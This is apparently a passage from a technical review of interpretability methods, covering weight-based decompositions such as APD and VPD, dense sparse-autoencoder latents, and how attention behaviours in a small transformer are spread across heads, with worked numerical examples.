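The bias of both methods towards single layers is easy to put in numbers. In the description length behind APD, each component in use costs

log₂C + α · (rank in matrix 1 + rank in matrix 2 + …) bits.

With C = 1,024 and α = 8, a component with one rank-one piece takes 18 bits. A component whose neurons are divided among three layers has three rank-one pieces and takes 34 bits, even if it computes the same function with the same number of neurons.

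The smooth stand-in that APD uses in training behaves similarly. Take a piece of W_in that reads one input and writes to several neurons, with a singular value of 1. If half of its squared length moves to a second layer, each half has a singular value of 0.71. With the power of 0.9 that Braun and colleagues used for these networks, the total penalty rises from 1 to 1.46, or to 1.83 if the piece is divided evenly among three layers. SPD's importance penalty for a fully needed function is 1 if the function is in one layer and 3 if it is spread over three.

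The bias affects which pieces a method keeps, not whether it joins pieces across layers. The ranks take the same number of bits whether the pieces are joined or separate, and joining them saves the bits for the extra names. Suppose a function gets 95% of its effect from one layer and 5% from another. Leaving out the small piece saves as many bits as leaving out the large one, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. But the components' weights still have to add up to the original weights, so the omitted piece has to go into some other component, where it doesn't belong.

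The bias also makes networks hard to compare. Braun and colleagues would like the measure to give the same number for two networks that run the same algorithm, even if one does it in a single layer and the other across several. Rank can't do this because it is a property of a matrix, and the number of matrices depends on the architecture.

They speculatively suggest a version of the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with redundant parameters learn. Roughly, the coefficient measures how quickly the range of nearby weight settings shrinks as the network's loss is required to stay closer to its present value. It is higher for mechanisms that need more weights to be set precisely. It depends on how the loss responds to the weights, regardless of which matrix each weight is in. Nobody has yet built it into a decomposition method.

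A simpler change, which Bushnaq and colleagues mention, is to give each subcomponent a rank-one part in every matrix of the network. A function spread over three layers could then be a single subcomponent with a single importance. But the subcomponents would be larger, and when a mechanism sits in only one matrix, training would have to set its subcomponent's parts in all the other matrices to zero.

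Some preference for compact components may be reasonable. Braun and colleagues note that, according to theories of computation in superposition, a network can contain many mechanisms without interference between them only if each has low rank or occupies few layers. But this bears on what networks are likely to contain, and doesn't justify counting the same computation differently in two architectures.

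### What a crosscoder would find

Crosscoders approach the problem of layers from the activation side. They give each latent one strength f, calculated from several layers together, and a separate direction for each layer *l*:

a⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ f₁d₁⁽ˡ⁾ + f₂d₂⁽ˡ⁾ + f₃d₃⁽ˡ⁾ + …

A crosscoder can represent a concept that persists through ten layers as one latent, whereas ten separate sparse autoencoders would represent it ten times. Braun and colleagues object to crosscoders because that latent still describes the results of the computation, not the computation itself.

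Nobody has trained a crosscoder on the three-layer network, but suppose one were trained on the stream before, between and after the layers. When input 42 is positive, each layer adds to the stream's value along that input's direction. The crosscoder could represent this growth with a single latent whose vector is a little longer at each successive point. That would describe the activations correctly and compactly, but it would not identify the neurons that produced the growth or show that all 102 functions use the same output matrices.

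Adding the neurons' activations to the crosscoder's data would show which neurons respond to input 42. But neither the crosscoder's weights nor a cross-layer transcoder's would have to sum to the network's weights.

A latent shared between layers isn't evidence that any mechanism spans them, because the residual stream carries every input forward by default. With all 51 neurons deleted, each input would still lie along the same direction at every point in the stream, and a crosscoder would still find one latent shared by all the layers.

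## An input that is always present, switched by sparse control bits

In the networks with 100 functions, nearly every input was zero nearly all the time, so a component and the direction it reads were usually inactive at the same time. In the hand-wired network described earlier, the number x is always present and four switches turn functions of x on and off, so a component can be inactive while the direction it reads is active. Braun and colleagues present this network as another test of components that span layers, but it is also their only worked example of components that read a dense input.

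### Four functions of one number

The switches are control bits, each 1 on 5% of inputs and otherwise 0, and x runs from 0 to 5. Each bit switches on its own function,

F(x) = p·cos(qx + r) + s·sin(tx + u) + v,

with seven randomly drawn coefficients. The output is the sum of whichever functions are on. All four bits are off on 81% of inputs, exactly one is on in 17%, and two or more are on in about 1%.

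The network approximates each curve with straight segments. Every function has ten ReLU neurons of its own, which Braun and colleagues picked at random from two layers, so it typically has some in each. Each neuron reads x and its function's bit from the residual stream, and all forty write to the same output entry. A neuron of this kind could compute

ReLU(x − 2 + 10(a − 1)),

where *a* is the control bit. With the bit on, this is ReLU(x − 2), which gives 1 at x = 3. With the bit off, the quantity inside the brackets is x − 12. That is never above −7, so the neuron outputs 0 at x = 3 and at every other x.

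A weighted sum of ReLU neurons with different thresholds is a line that bends at each threshold. For instance, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) rises from x = 0 to x = 2 and then falls at the same rate. Ten neurons can approximate these waves fairly closely, because neither wave completes a full cycle between 0 and 5.

### When the network needs the weights

The direction that carries x is active on almost every input, and its value doesn't depend on the bits, so you can't tell from it which function is running. The output direction doesn't help much either, because all four functions write to it and it holds only a partial sum between the two layers.

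The weights are different. The example neuron can also be written as ReLU(x + 10a − 12), where 1 and 10 are its input weights and −12 is its bias, which APD leaves alone. Multiplying both input weights by a number m between 0 and 1 gives

ReLU(m(x + 10a) − 12).

With the bit off, m·x is at most 5, so the output is 0 for every m. Shrinking or removing these weights therefore doesn't change the output, even though x is still present. With the bit on and x = 3, scaling the weights to 95% lowers the output from 1 to 0.35, and scaling them to 90% lowers it to 0.

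APD's gradients also show which weights are idle. With the bit off, the neuron is on the flat part of the ReLU, so its weights get an attribution of zero. With the bit on, x = 3 and an output weight of 1, the attribution is 14, although removing the weights changes the output by only 1. The attribution is a poor estimate of the size of the effect, but it still separates the needed weights from the idle ones.

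Dividing the weights by the direction they read would require more components on average. Suppose one component held all the weights that read x, and four others held the weights that read the bits, along with the matching output weights. An input with one bit on would need two components, and the average over all inputs would be 0.39, compared with 0.2 when each function has its own component.

### What APD recovered

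In the example Braun and colleagues show, APD roughly finds the four functions. Most of the weights in each component belong to one function, and when the network runs on only the selected components, its output matches all four curves almost exactly.

However, some components contain weights where the original network has none. One component is missing its output weights in the second layer and another in the first, and both sets seem to have ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked this run from many with different numbers of layers and functions, and that minor changes to the settings greatly disrupted training. They suspect that APD works poorly on hand-coded weights. The simplicity term's bias towards single layers could also explain the misplaced output weights.

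The network's design may have made this mistake easier. Because all the neurons write to a single output entry, each layer's output matrix has rank one, however many functions it serves. A component can therefore include another function's output weights without increasing its rank. While the other function's bit is off, its neurons are inactive, so the extra weights have no effect. When that bit is on, APD can compensate for the mistake by selecting both components. The close match to the curves therefore doesn't show that APD divided the weights correctly. Braun and colleagues report no removal test for this network like the one they ran on the 100 functions.

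### How much the control bits give away

The control bits are sparse directions, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream could give each bit a latent that is active exactly when the network uses the matching component. If a feature is whatever property of the input sets off a mechanism, as Braun and colleagues propose, then the feature here is "bit 2 is on", which is sparse even though x, the number the mechanism works on, is dense. The autoencoder would still not show the shape of the curve that the network applies to x or which neurons produce it.

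A transcoder could provide much of that. Its latents can compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a threshold, as the network's neurons do, so forty of them could copy the two layers exactly. None would be active on more than about 5% of inputs. Training might not find this solution, but the dense x doesn't rule it out. The example therefore counts much more against dictionaries that have to reconstruct x than against those that imitate a layer.

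The network is also easy to decompose by hand, because no two functions share a neuron. Sorting the neurons by the bit they read gives the right four groups without any training. A harder test would drop the bits, let the functions share neurons, and have one function apply only when x is above 4.75. If x is spread evenly over its range, the network would still need that function's weights on only one input in twenty, but no sparse direction in the stream would indicate when the function applies.

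### Latents that fire on many tokens

Language models also seem to carry dense quantities. Sparse autoencoders trained on them learn some latents that fire on a large share of tokens, even though the training favours sparsity. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, so many dense latents are still inactive on most tokens.

Some researchers have doubted whether these latents are real. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that the two densest latents were the same in every autoencoder examined on GPT-2 small. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more often later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, mostly near the start. These patterns suggest a real signal, but the ten densest latents often included two that pointed in opposite directions. The researchers conjectured that the second only cancelled false readings in the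 first, which would be a sign that training had gone wrong.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, they should have appeared after the first removal too.

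Opposite pairs also have a harmless explanation. A latent's coefficient can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to cover both ends of a line. The number x in the gated network would probably appear this way, with one latent firing when x is above its average and the other when x is below it, each on about half of all inputs.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense latents do. Several track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. At the layer they studied most closely, near the end of the model, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the chances of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect the model's confidence. Deleting one such direction lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, and the effect shrank considerably when they froze the step that rescales the activation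 vector. This suggests the model uses the direction to control that rescaling.

Another group seems to change meaning with the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a second model which of the two meanings the continuation matched. With examples from the same passage, the second model found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs, compared with 53% to 80% with examples from other passages.

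Fewer than half of the dense latents have an explanation so far, and Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible meanings for six, mostly related to grammar and punctuation. They were surprised that feature splitting hadn't broken these up. They found no opposite pairs, but had no reason to expect any, because a transcoder's features describe transformations, and inputs at opposite ends of a line don't necessarily need opposite transformations.

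### Real signals and arbitrary latents

The individual latents may not be real even when the signal is. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the dense subspace stays much the same when training uses a different random seed, but the latents within it change, just as the identity map could be split into many different pairs of pieces.

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents with a penalty that includes the square of how often each latent fires. Splitting a latent that fires on 30% of tokens into two that each fire on 15% halves the squared term, from 0.09 to 0.045. The penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. However, Smith and colleagues weren't sure this was desirable, because the penalty may just split a dense latent into several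 rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. VPD's frequency penalty carries less of this risk, because its masks test whether a split is justified. A commenter objected that the dense latents might be axes of a real multidimensional feature, and the team agreed that something like this was plausible.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give the clearest case of a real signal that autoencoders represent with arbitrary latents. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a few activations are so large that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. Many autoencoders limit how many latents fire but not how strongly, so they can build this direction out of latents that point only partly along it. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the latents (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to it when each has a strength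 of about 0.83. The latents (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also add up to it when each has a strength of 0.625, and another training run might learn those instead.

This also misleads anyone who ranks latents by removing them. Removing the second latent in the first pair leaves the reconstruction off by 0.5 along the main direction and by 0.67 sideways, where nothing cancels the first latent any more. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that the sideways error alone accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing a top-ranked latent. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Subtracting the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed this. In models whose top latents had been less reproducible than average, the share of top latents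 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

A dominant direction isn't always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the huge activations occur mainly on the first token. Delisle and Tan's result doesn't invalidate the deletion experiment on Gemma 2 2B, because the two Gemma models they tested were the least affected.

### From dense directions to the weights that read them

Sun and colleagues name APD as one technique that might find features that aren't sparse. Whether it would help depends on how often the model needs the weights that read a dense direction, and a latent's firing rate doesn't measure this. Sun and colleagues suggest that position is always relevant, since a model must know how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. The weights that read position might then be in use at every token, like a few of the attention pieces in the language model that Goodfire decomposed.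 Or they might matter only where a sentence could plausibly end, and so resemble the gated functions of x. The latent for position would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require removing the weights in the middle of a sentence and checking whether the prediction changes.

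## Attention behaviours shared between heads in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran removals of this kind throughout the language model they decomposed in 2026 and found a few weights that the model needs at almost every token. Their best-studied examples are in attention. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. Most of the pieces VPD found have weight in several heads.

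### The model and its attention layers

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model, a small standard transformer, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, each with an attention block followed by a block of 3,072 neurons. The residual stream has 768 entries, and the model reads up to 512 tokens at a time. More than half of the model's 67 million weights only translate between tokens and vectors, and VPD did not decompose these.

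About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still in use at the end of training, and the model needs about 205 of them at a typical token. Layer 1 has the fewest, with 848 in use and about 19 needed per token. Most of the work on attention concerns this layer.

Each attention layer has six heads. At every token, a head computes three vectors of 128 entries from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to score each position. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, which determine how much the head attends to each position. The head mixes the values in those proportions, and an output matrix converts the mixture into what the head adds to the residual stream.

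In layer 1, VPD produced 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. Fifteen is a small number for a query matrix with 768 rows and columns. Within the accuracy of the decomposition, which is far from perfect, 15 readings of the current token are enough to determine where all six heads attend. Many pieces respond to something recognisable. For example, one key piece is active on newlines and the ends of documents, and one value piece is active on "and", "or" and "but".

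### A score as a sum over pairs

To see how pieces direct attention, take a query at position t and a key at an earlier position s, with activations x_t and x_s. The score in head h is

score = (W_Q x_t)ᵀ R_τ (W_K x_s),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, τ = t − s is the distance between the two tokens, and R_τ is a rotation that depends only on this distance. (Models usually also divide the score by a constant.) Replacing each matrix with the sum of its rank-one pieces and multiplying out gives

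score = Σ_{c,c′} (V_c · x_t) · (U_cᵀ R_τ U_c′) · (V_c′ · x_s),

where c runs over the query pieces and c′ over the key pieces. Each pair of pieces contributes a product of three numbers. The first is how strongly the query piece reads the current token, and the last is how strongly the key piece reads the earlier token. The middle number depends on the weights, the head and the distance, but not on the text.

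The rotation comes from a common way of telling transformers about word order, called rotary position embedding. It treats the 128 entries of a query or key as 64 points in 64 planes and turns each point by an angle proportional to the distance, at a different speed in each plane. Suppose there were only three planes, turning by 90, 30 and 10 degrees per token, and the weights lined up the query and key vectors at a distance of one token. The middle number would then be

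cos(90°·(τ − 1)) + cos(30°·(τ − 1)) + cos(10°·(τ − 1)).

This is 3 for the previous token, 1.85 for both the current token and the one two back, and 0.44 for the one three back. It rises again to 1.27 for the token five back, but with 64 planes the weights have much more freedom to cancel such rises. Softmax uses exponentials, so if both readings were 1 and nothing else differed, the gap between 3 and 0.44 would give the previous token about 13 times as much attention as the one three back.

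A pair of rank-one pieces can therefore produce stronger attention at certain distances, even though each piece reads only one direction and neither reads a position from the residual stream. The effect comes from how the two vectors they write line up after the rotation.

Bushnaq and colleagues adjust the middle number and call the result the static interaction strength. They multiply it by the lengths of the two V vectors, because lengthening V and shortening U by the same factor leaves a piece unchanged. Flipping the signs of both U and V also leaves a piece unchanged, so the sign of a reading is arbitrary. They correct for this by using the sign the reading usually has on tokens where the piece matters. Finally, they standardise the numbers within each head, because each head applies its own softmax.

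### Looking at the recent past

In most language models, some heads attend mainly to the previous token. The clearest case in this model is head 1 of layer 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Several other heads in the layer also put a large share of their attention on recent tokens.

Query piece 316 and key piece 329 of this layer are the two pieces mentioned earlier that the model needs on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Each is the largest in its matrix and has most weight in head 1, but also has substantial weight in other heads. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and to varying degrees in every other head except head 4.

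If both readings were the same on every token, this pair would favour recent tokens by an amount that depended only on distance, not on the text. This would affect attention only because the amount changes with distance, since softmax cancels anything added equally to every position's score.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the pair's role by removing the query pieces and measuring how much each head then attended to tokens at each distance. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others did not visibly change the average.

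The contrast between 316 and the other query pieces is less informative than it looks, because the model needs most pieces in this layer on only a fraction of tokens. Removing one of them can hardly change an average over all tokens. For example, a piece that doubled a head's attention to the previous token on 2% of tokens would barely affect the average. Removing 316 also removes its interactions with all 48 key pieces, so this test doesn't single out piece 329. A second check isolates the pair by subtracting only the contribution of 316 and 329 from the scores on sample prompts. Attention to the recent past then disappears in the heads that had shown it.

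### One reading, several heads

A rank-one piece can easily span heads. The layer stacks the query matrices of its six heads into one matrix with 768 rows, 128 for each head. A piece UVᵀ of this matrix computes one number, V · x, and multiplies it by a different stretch of U for each head. Most query and key pieces in the layer have some weight in every head, and none is confined to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this spread alone as only weak evidence of shared computation.

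Suppose heads 0 and 1 each had their own rank-one piece that read the same direction V. The sum of the two pieces would also have rank one, because it would read V once and write to both heads. At a token where both pieces are needed, VPD's importance penalty is 2 if they are separate and 1 if they are combined. Training should therefore combine them whenever the same reading is needed in both heads at the same tokens.

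The experiments show that several heads use the same value, read along one direction, but not whether the model has a single previous-token mechanism spread over five heads or five mechanisms that happen to read the same direction. Piece 316 is necessary at nearly every token, so the data contains few cases where one head's share is necessary and another's is not. One could learn more by deleting the part of U that belongs to one head and checking whether the predictions change.

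Whether the heads do the same job also depends on what information they move. Multiplying a head's output matrix by its value matrix gives a matrix M of rank 128 at most, which describes everything the head can move. To compare the subspaces that two heads read, Bushnaq and colleagues computed MᵀM for each head, flattened the results into vectors and took their cosine similarity. They used MMᵀ for the subspaces that the heads write. The similarity is 1 if the heads read the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14. They also gave more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, and compared the results with random matrices treated in the same way.

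For the five heads involved, the overlap in what they read was about the same as for random matrices or slightly lower, and the overlap in what they write was about the same or slightly higher. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information from the recent past, perhaps because one head can't carry enough. These overlaps make it unlikely that the five heads are copies of one another, but unrelated heads would also be expected to overlap about as much as random matrices. Only pairs with clearly lower overlap therefore suggest a division of labour. Head 1 had such low overlaps with some heads, but not with heads 0 and 2.

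Attending to the previous token therefore takes one direction on the query side and one on the key side, while the information the heads move can span many dimensions. VPD represents that information with many rank-one value and output pieces. It allows only rank-one pieces, so it could not have found a single piece that reads a multidimensional subspace.

The evidence on constant use is stronger. Piece 316 is a trained part of a language model, and the model needs it for almost every token. VPD still separated it from the other query pieces, most of which the model needs much less often.

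### Punctuation further back

Query piece 316 also takes part in a second behaviour, with key piece 119. Piece 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common linking words such as "and", and is necessary to the model on 16% of tokens. The two pieces tend to interact most strongly at longer distances. Piece 316 writes the same vector as before, but piece 119 writes a different key vector, so the two vectors line up after a different amount of rotation.

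As a result, the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, over different ranges. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundary tokens a few positions back, while head 4 can attend to ones much further back. In head 1, the pair mainly makes a boundary token attend to itself. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that later layers need this information to close brackets or to determine whether a passage is inside a quotation. At least 17 value pieces tend to be in use together with key piece 119, so the heads again retrieve many different kinds of information. The evidence for this behaviour comes from the weights and the pair's contributions on sample prompts, and doesn't include a removal test like the one for 316.

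Query piece 316 is almost always active, and the key piece it pairs with determines what the heads attend to, so "previous-token piece" would be the wrong name for it. Key piece 329 is also nearly always active, so that pair acts as a default. When 316 pairs with key piece 119, the computation depends on the text.

### Verbs that look for "it" and "there"

The third behaviour has no always-on piece. Query piece 308 responds strongly to linking verbs, such as "seems" and forms of "to be". Its weight is mostly in head 3, with some in head 5 and very little elsewhere, so fewer heads share this computation.

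On many of these verbs, removing piece 308 doesn't affect the model's prediction, even when the piece responds strongly, as it does to "is" in "the challenge is enormous". Removing it does affect the prediction in "There are simply different drinks". The piece usually matters when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually doesn't after "she" or "they".

This is because the pair's contribution to an attention score is the product of three numbers. Suppose piece 308's reading on a verb is 3, the middle number is 0.5, and a key piece's reading on an earlier "it" is 2. The pair then adds 3 to the score of "it", which multiplies its attention by about 20 relative to the other positions. If the key piece's reading is 0 on every earlier token, the pair adds nothing, however strongly piece 308 reads the verb. The earlier word acts like the switch in the hand-wired network, where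 a number x was always present but mattered only when the switch was on.

Two key pieces can complete the match. Piece 218 responds to "it", and piece 485 responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Neither is very precise. Piece 218 can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and piece 485 misses some cases of "it" that piece 218 catches, as in "make it probable". The same four value pieces are most likely to be in use with either key piece, but a fifth goes only with piece 485. One of the four also accompanies attention to punctuation.

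Piece 485 also shows how causal importance differs from the activation of an autoencoder latent. The piece tends to matter on "there" when a linking verb follows. The model's activations at "there" can't depend on whether a verb follows, because the model processes tokens in order. A latent computed from the activation at "there" can't depend on it either. VPD's predictor takes the whole text as input, so the causal importance it predicts can depend on whether a later token will use this key.

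### What researchers had learned from activations

Researchers studying activations had already found signs that attention behaviours are spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described preliminary results from Anthropic on an 18-layer model. They trained a kind of transcoder with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer. Each feature moves between tokens along its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret.

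Jermyn and colleagues call this attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to keep that term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, and a layer can share behaviours between heads without doing that.

This transcoder takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why the heads attend where they do. To study that, Jermyn and colleagues trained separate query and key features and let each query feature interact with only one matching key feature. With one direction per feature, they struggled to match the real attention patterns using a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand features. These all served induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers suspected that one direction per feature might not be enough and began trying features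 with several.

VPD's rank-one pieces seem to succeed where these features failed, but their task was easier. Any query piece can interact with any key piece, so the 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces of layer 1 form 720 pairs in every head. VPD was also applied to a much smaller model, and it only has to preserve that model's predictions, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried to match the attention patterns themselves.

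Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, kept the model's query and key matrices and decomposed only the activations that enter them. If a sparse autoencoder writes each activation as a sum of directions d with strengths f, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_{i,j} f_i(x_t) · (d_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_j) · f_j(x_s).

This has the same form as the sum over pieces. The middle number again comes from the model's weights, so the method explains part of the computation and not just its results. But the directions are those that best describe the activations, whereas VPD looks for directions that the query and key weights read. Whatever the autoencoder misses remains as an error term. Kamath and colleagues leave out rotary positions, though they expect the method to extend to them. The previous-token behaviour depends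 mostly on this rotation.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was given a passage that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later repeats "Aunt Mary", and it continued with "Sue". Two kinds of match drew its attention to the earlier "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the current token matched features for "the token after Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Crossed pairs, which combine a feature from one match with a feature from the other, contributed little. A table with strong entries for the two matches and almost nothing for the crossed pairs has rank two, like the two-dimensional identity matrix. A single pair of rank-one pieces couldn't produce it, because a query piece that read both features would also respond to the crossed pairs.

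This shows that the attention here used at least two dimensions at each end. These dimensions may not belong to one mechanism, since two independent rank-one mechanisms would give the same table. Under the description-length rule, that depends on whether the model generally uses the two matches together, which we can't tell from one prompt.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures a feature's dimension directly by comparing how queries and keys vary together when the feature is present and when it is absent. The difference isolates the subspace that the feature occupies in the queries and in the keys, along with its rank. The method recovers the correct ranks in a setting where they are known, and interventions in trained attention heads support the subspaces it finds. It could be a useful check on VPD because it doesn't assume rank one.

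### Induction heads and GPT-2 small

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith had applied SPD to attention in a toy transformer with two layers of one head each. Its input was a list of random tokens with a special marker at a random place and again at the end, and it had to predict the token after the first marker. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token carrying that information and copies its identity.

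SPD used only one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix, but 11 in the second layer's value matrix. Christensen and Smith explain that this last matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, which a single direction can't do reliably. As in the larger model, copying the content at a position takes more directions than finding the position. But only about five of the 11 pieces are active on a typical input, so they don't behave like a single block.

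With only the pieces needed for the task in place, attention in the second layer hardly changed, but attention in the first layer differed noticeably from the original. Christensen and Smith scored only the prediction at the final token, which may explain the difference, because most of the first layer's attention has no effect on that prediction.

A decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, yielded 96 active components across both. Three components in the first MLP layer responded to parts of the names, two for Bryant and one for Woods. Suppressing their directions made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport, but it could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. These components are outside attention, and two sentences aren't enough to tell what else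 the model uses them for.

Christensen and Smith also point out that a head with no active query or key pieces still attends equally to every position, since all its scores are zero. This complicates counting attention pieces, because zero importance for a head's query and key pieces means only that uniform attention is good enough, not that the head does nothing.

*Weights Read and Write Features* covers all 72 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small with a different method. An encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder's selects which rank-one pieces are active, and the pieces are trained to reproduce each matrix's output. They don't have to add up to the weights or preserve the output when arbitrary combinations of them are removed. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, who developed the method, examined a previous-token head in layer 4 on a sentence about Mary and John. The four strongest contributions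 came from two query pieces and two key pieces that were active on nearly every token of the sentence. More specific pieces also contributed, such as a query piece for tokens that follow a name, which matched a key piece for names.

Removing the general components weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. At "went", which follows "John", removing the name-specific components had a larger effect. Previous-token attention in GPT-2 small therefore seems to combine a general mechanism with mechanisms specific to certain kinds of token. In an induction head in layer 5, subtracting one query component for names and one key component for tokens after names removed the attention pattern entirely.

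The general pieces are active on 8.5% and 23.2% of all tokens, far less often than the always-on pieces in the smaller model. These figures aren't comparable with VPD's, because the encoder keeps an average of 32 pieces active per matrix regardless of how many the model uses. The encoder also makes query, key and value pieces with the same number fire on the same tokens. So when a query piece and a key piece with the same number work together, their shared timing comes from the method's design and isn't a finding about GPT-2.

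## Joining pieces across matrices and layers in a language model

Each of these attention behaviours depends on pieces in several matrices, and VPD leaves those pieces separate. Bushnaq and colleagues added a step after training that groups the rank-one pieces into components.

### Grouping pieces by shared use

The blog post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* compares joining pieces to sorting a bicycle's parts by the situations in which each one matters. Bushnaq and colleagues require only enough overlap to shorten the description, not exact agreement.

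They treat a piece as in use at a token if its causal importance there exceeds 0.01, and a group as in use if any of its pieces is. For k groups, the quantity to minimise is

L = Σᵢ sᵢ · (log₂k + α · rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i is in use and rᵢ is its total rank over all the matrices it touches. For two pieces in a large dictionary, this comes down to the joining rule given earlier.

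Every piece starts as its own group. At each step, the program calculates how much each possible merger of two groups would change L and ranks the mergers from best to worst. It then picks one at random, weighted heavily toward the top of the ranking, because always taking the best merger could lead to a dead end. The best merger has an 18% chance of being picked, and the best five together have 63%. The program continues until a single group remains, then keeps the groups from the step where merging stopped shortening the description.

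Under this objective, joining two unrelated pieces can shorten the description if both are rare. Each merger leaves one fewer group to name, which makes every name in the description very slightly shorter. With about 10,000 pieces, 205 of them in use at a typical token, this saves roughly 30,000 bits over a million tokens. Suppose two unrelated pieces are each in use at 1,000 of those tokens, and never at the same one. With α at 8, joining them adds 16,000 bits for idle ranks, so the merger still shortens the description. The joining rule for pairs leaves out this saving, which matters only for rare pieces.

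A higher α makes such accidental merges less likely. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding how often two pieces should coincide before they join. If two equally common pieces should join only when each is in use at least 90% of the time the other is, α should be about 60. At that value, two unrelated pieces would merge only if each were in use at fewer than about 250 tokens in a million. They didn't tune α carefully, so they warn that their components may not be the best possible grouping.

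They rarely used the groups. One exception is a component that spans two layers, in their study of how the model closes a bracket.

### Closing an angle bracket

Given the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 as the next token. To do this, it has to carry information from the first token to the fourth.

Bushnaq and colleagues first narrowed down the pieces involved. They kept the pieces fixed and fitted new causal importances that had to preserve only this one prediction, under both random and adversarial masks. This left 158 pieces at various positions, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. To trace how these pieces affect one another, they calculated an attribution for each pair:

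attribution(1 → 2) = (∂a₂/∂a₁) · a₁ · g₁.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the readings of the earlier and later pieces, and g₁ is the importance of the earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues block the gradient from passing through any third piece, so the attribution covers only direct effects. This gives an attribution graph, with pieces as nodes and attributions as arrows.

In layer 1, the model uses query piece 316 at v, which is needed at almost every position. This piece matches key pieces 329 and 119 at the opening bracket, so attention to recent tokens and attention to punctuation both help fetch the bracket's information. Eight value pieces carry this information. Three are fairly specific to angle brackets, and the others respond to wider classes of delimiter or, in one case, to the start of a text. Five output pieces then write the result at v, and one of them matters mainly while an angle bracket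 is unclosed.

Layer 2 fetches information from the opening bracket again, partly because of layer 1's output. It uses two query pieces at v, and one of them, piece 279, receives a high attribution from a layer 1 output piece active on markup and code. The query matches key pieces at the bracket, and nine value pieces and fourteen output pieces carry the information to v. Layer 3 adds a little through ordinary attention to recent tokens.

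The two largest attributions to the final prediction come from pieces that write the output of the neuron blocks, piece 1560 in layer 2 and piece 1414 in layer 3. Bushnaq and colleagues removed various pieces from the full model and recorded the probability of the closing bracket:

| Pieces removed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention output pieces at v | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention output pieces at v | 0.020 |
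| Layer 3 attention output pieces, except one | 0.498 |
| Neuron piece 1414 (layer 3) | 0.158 |
| Neuron piece 1560 (layer 2) | 0.243 |
| Both neuron pieces | 0.046 |

(The exception in layer 3 is a piece that seems to set the general size of the activations. Removing it ruins the prediction, but probably not because it has anything to do with brackets.)

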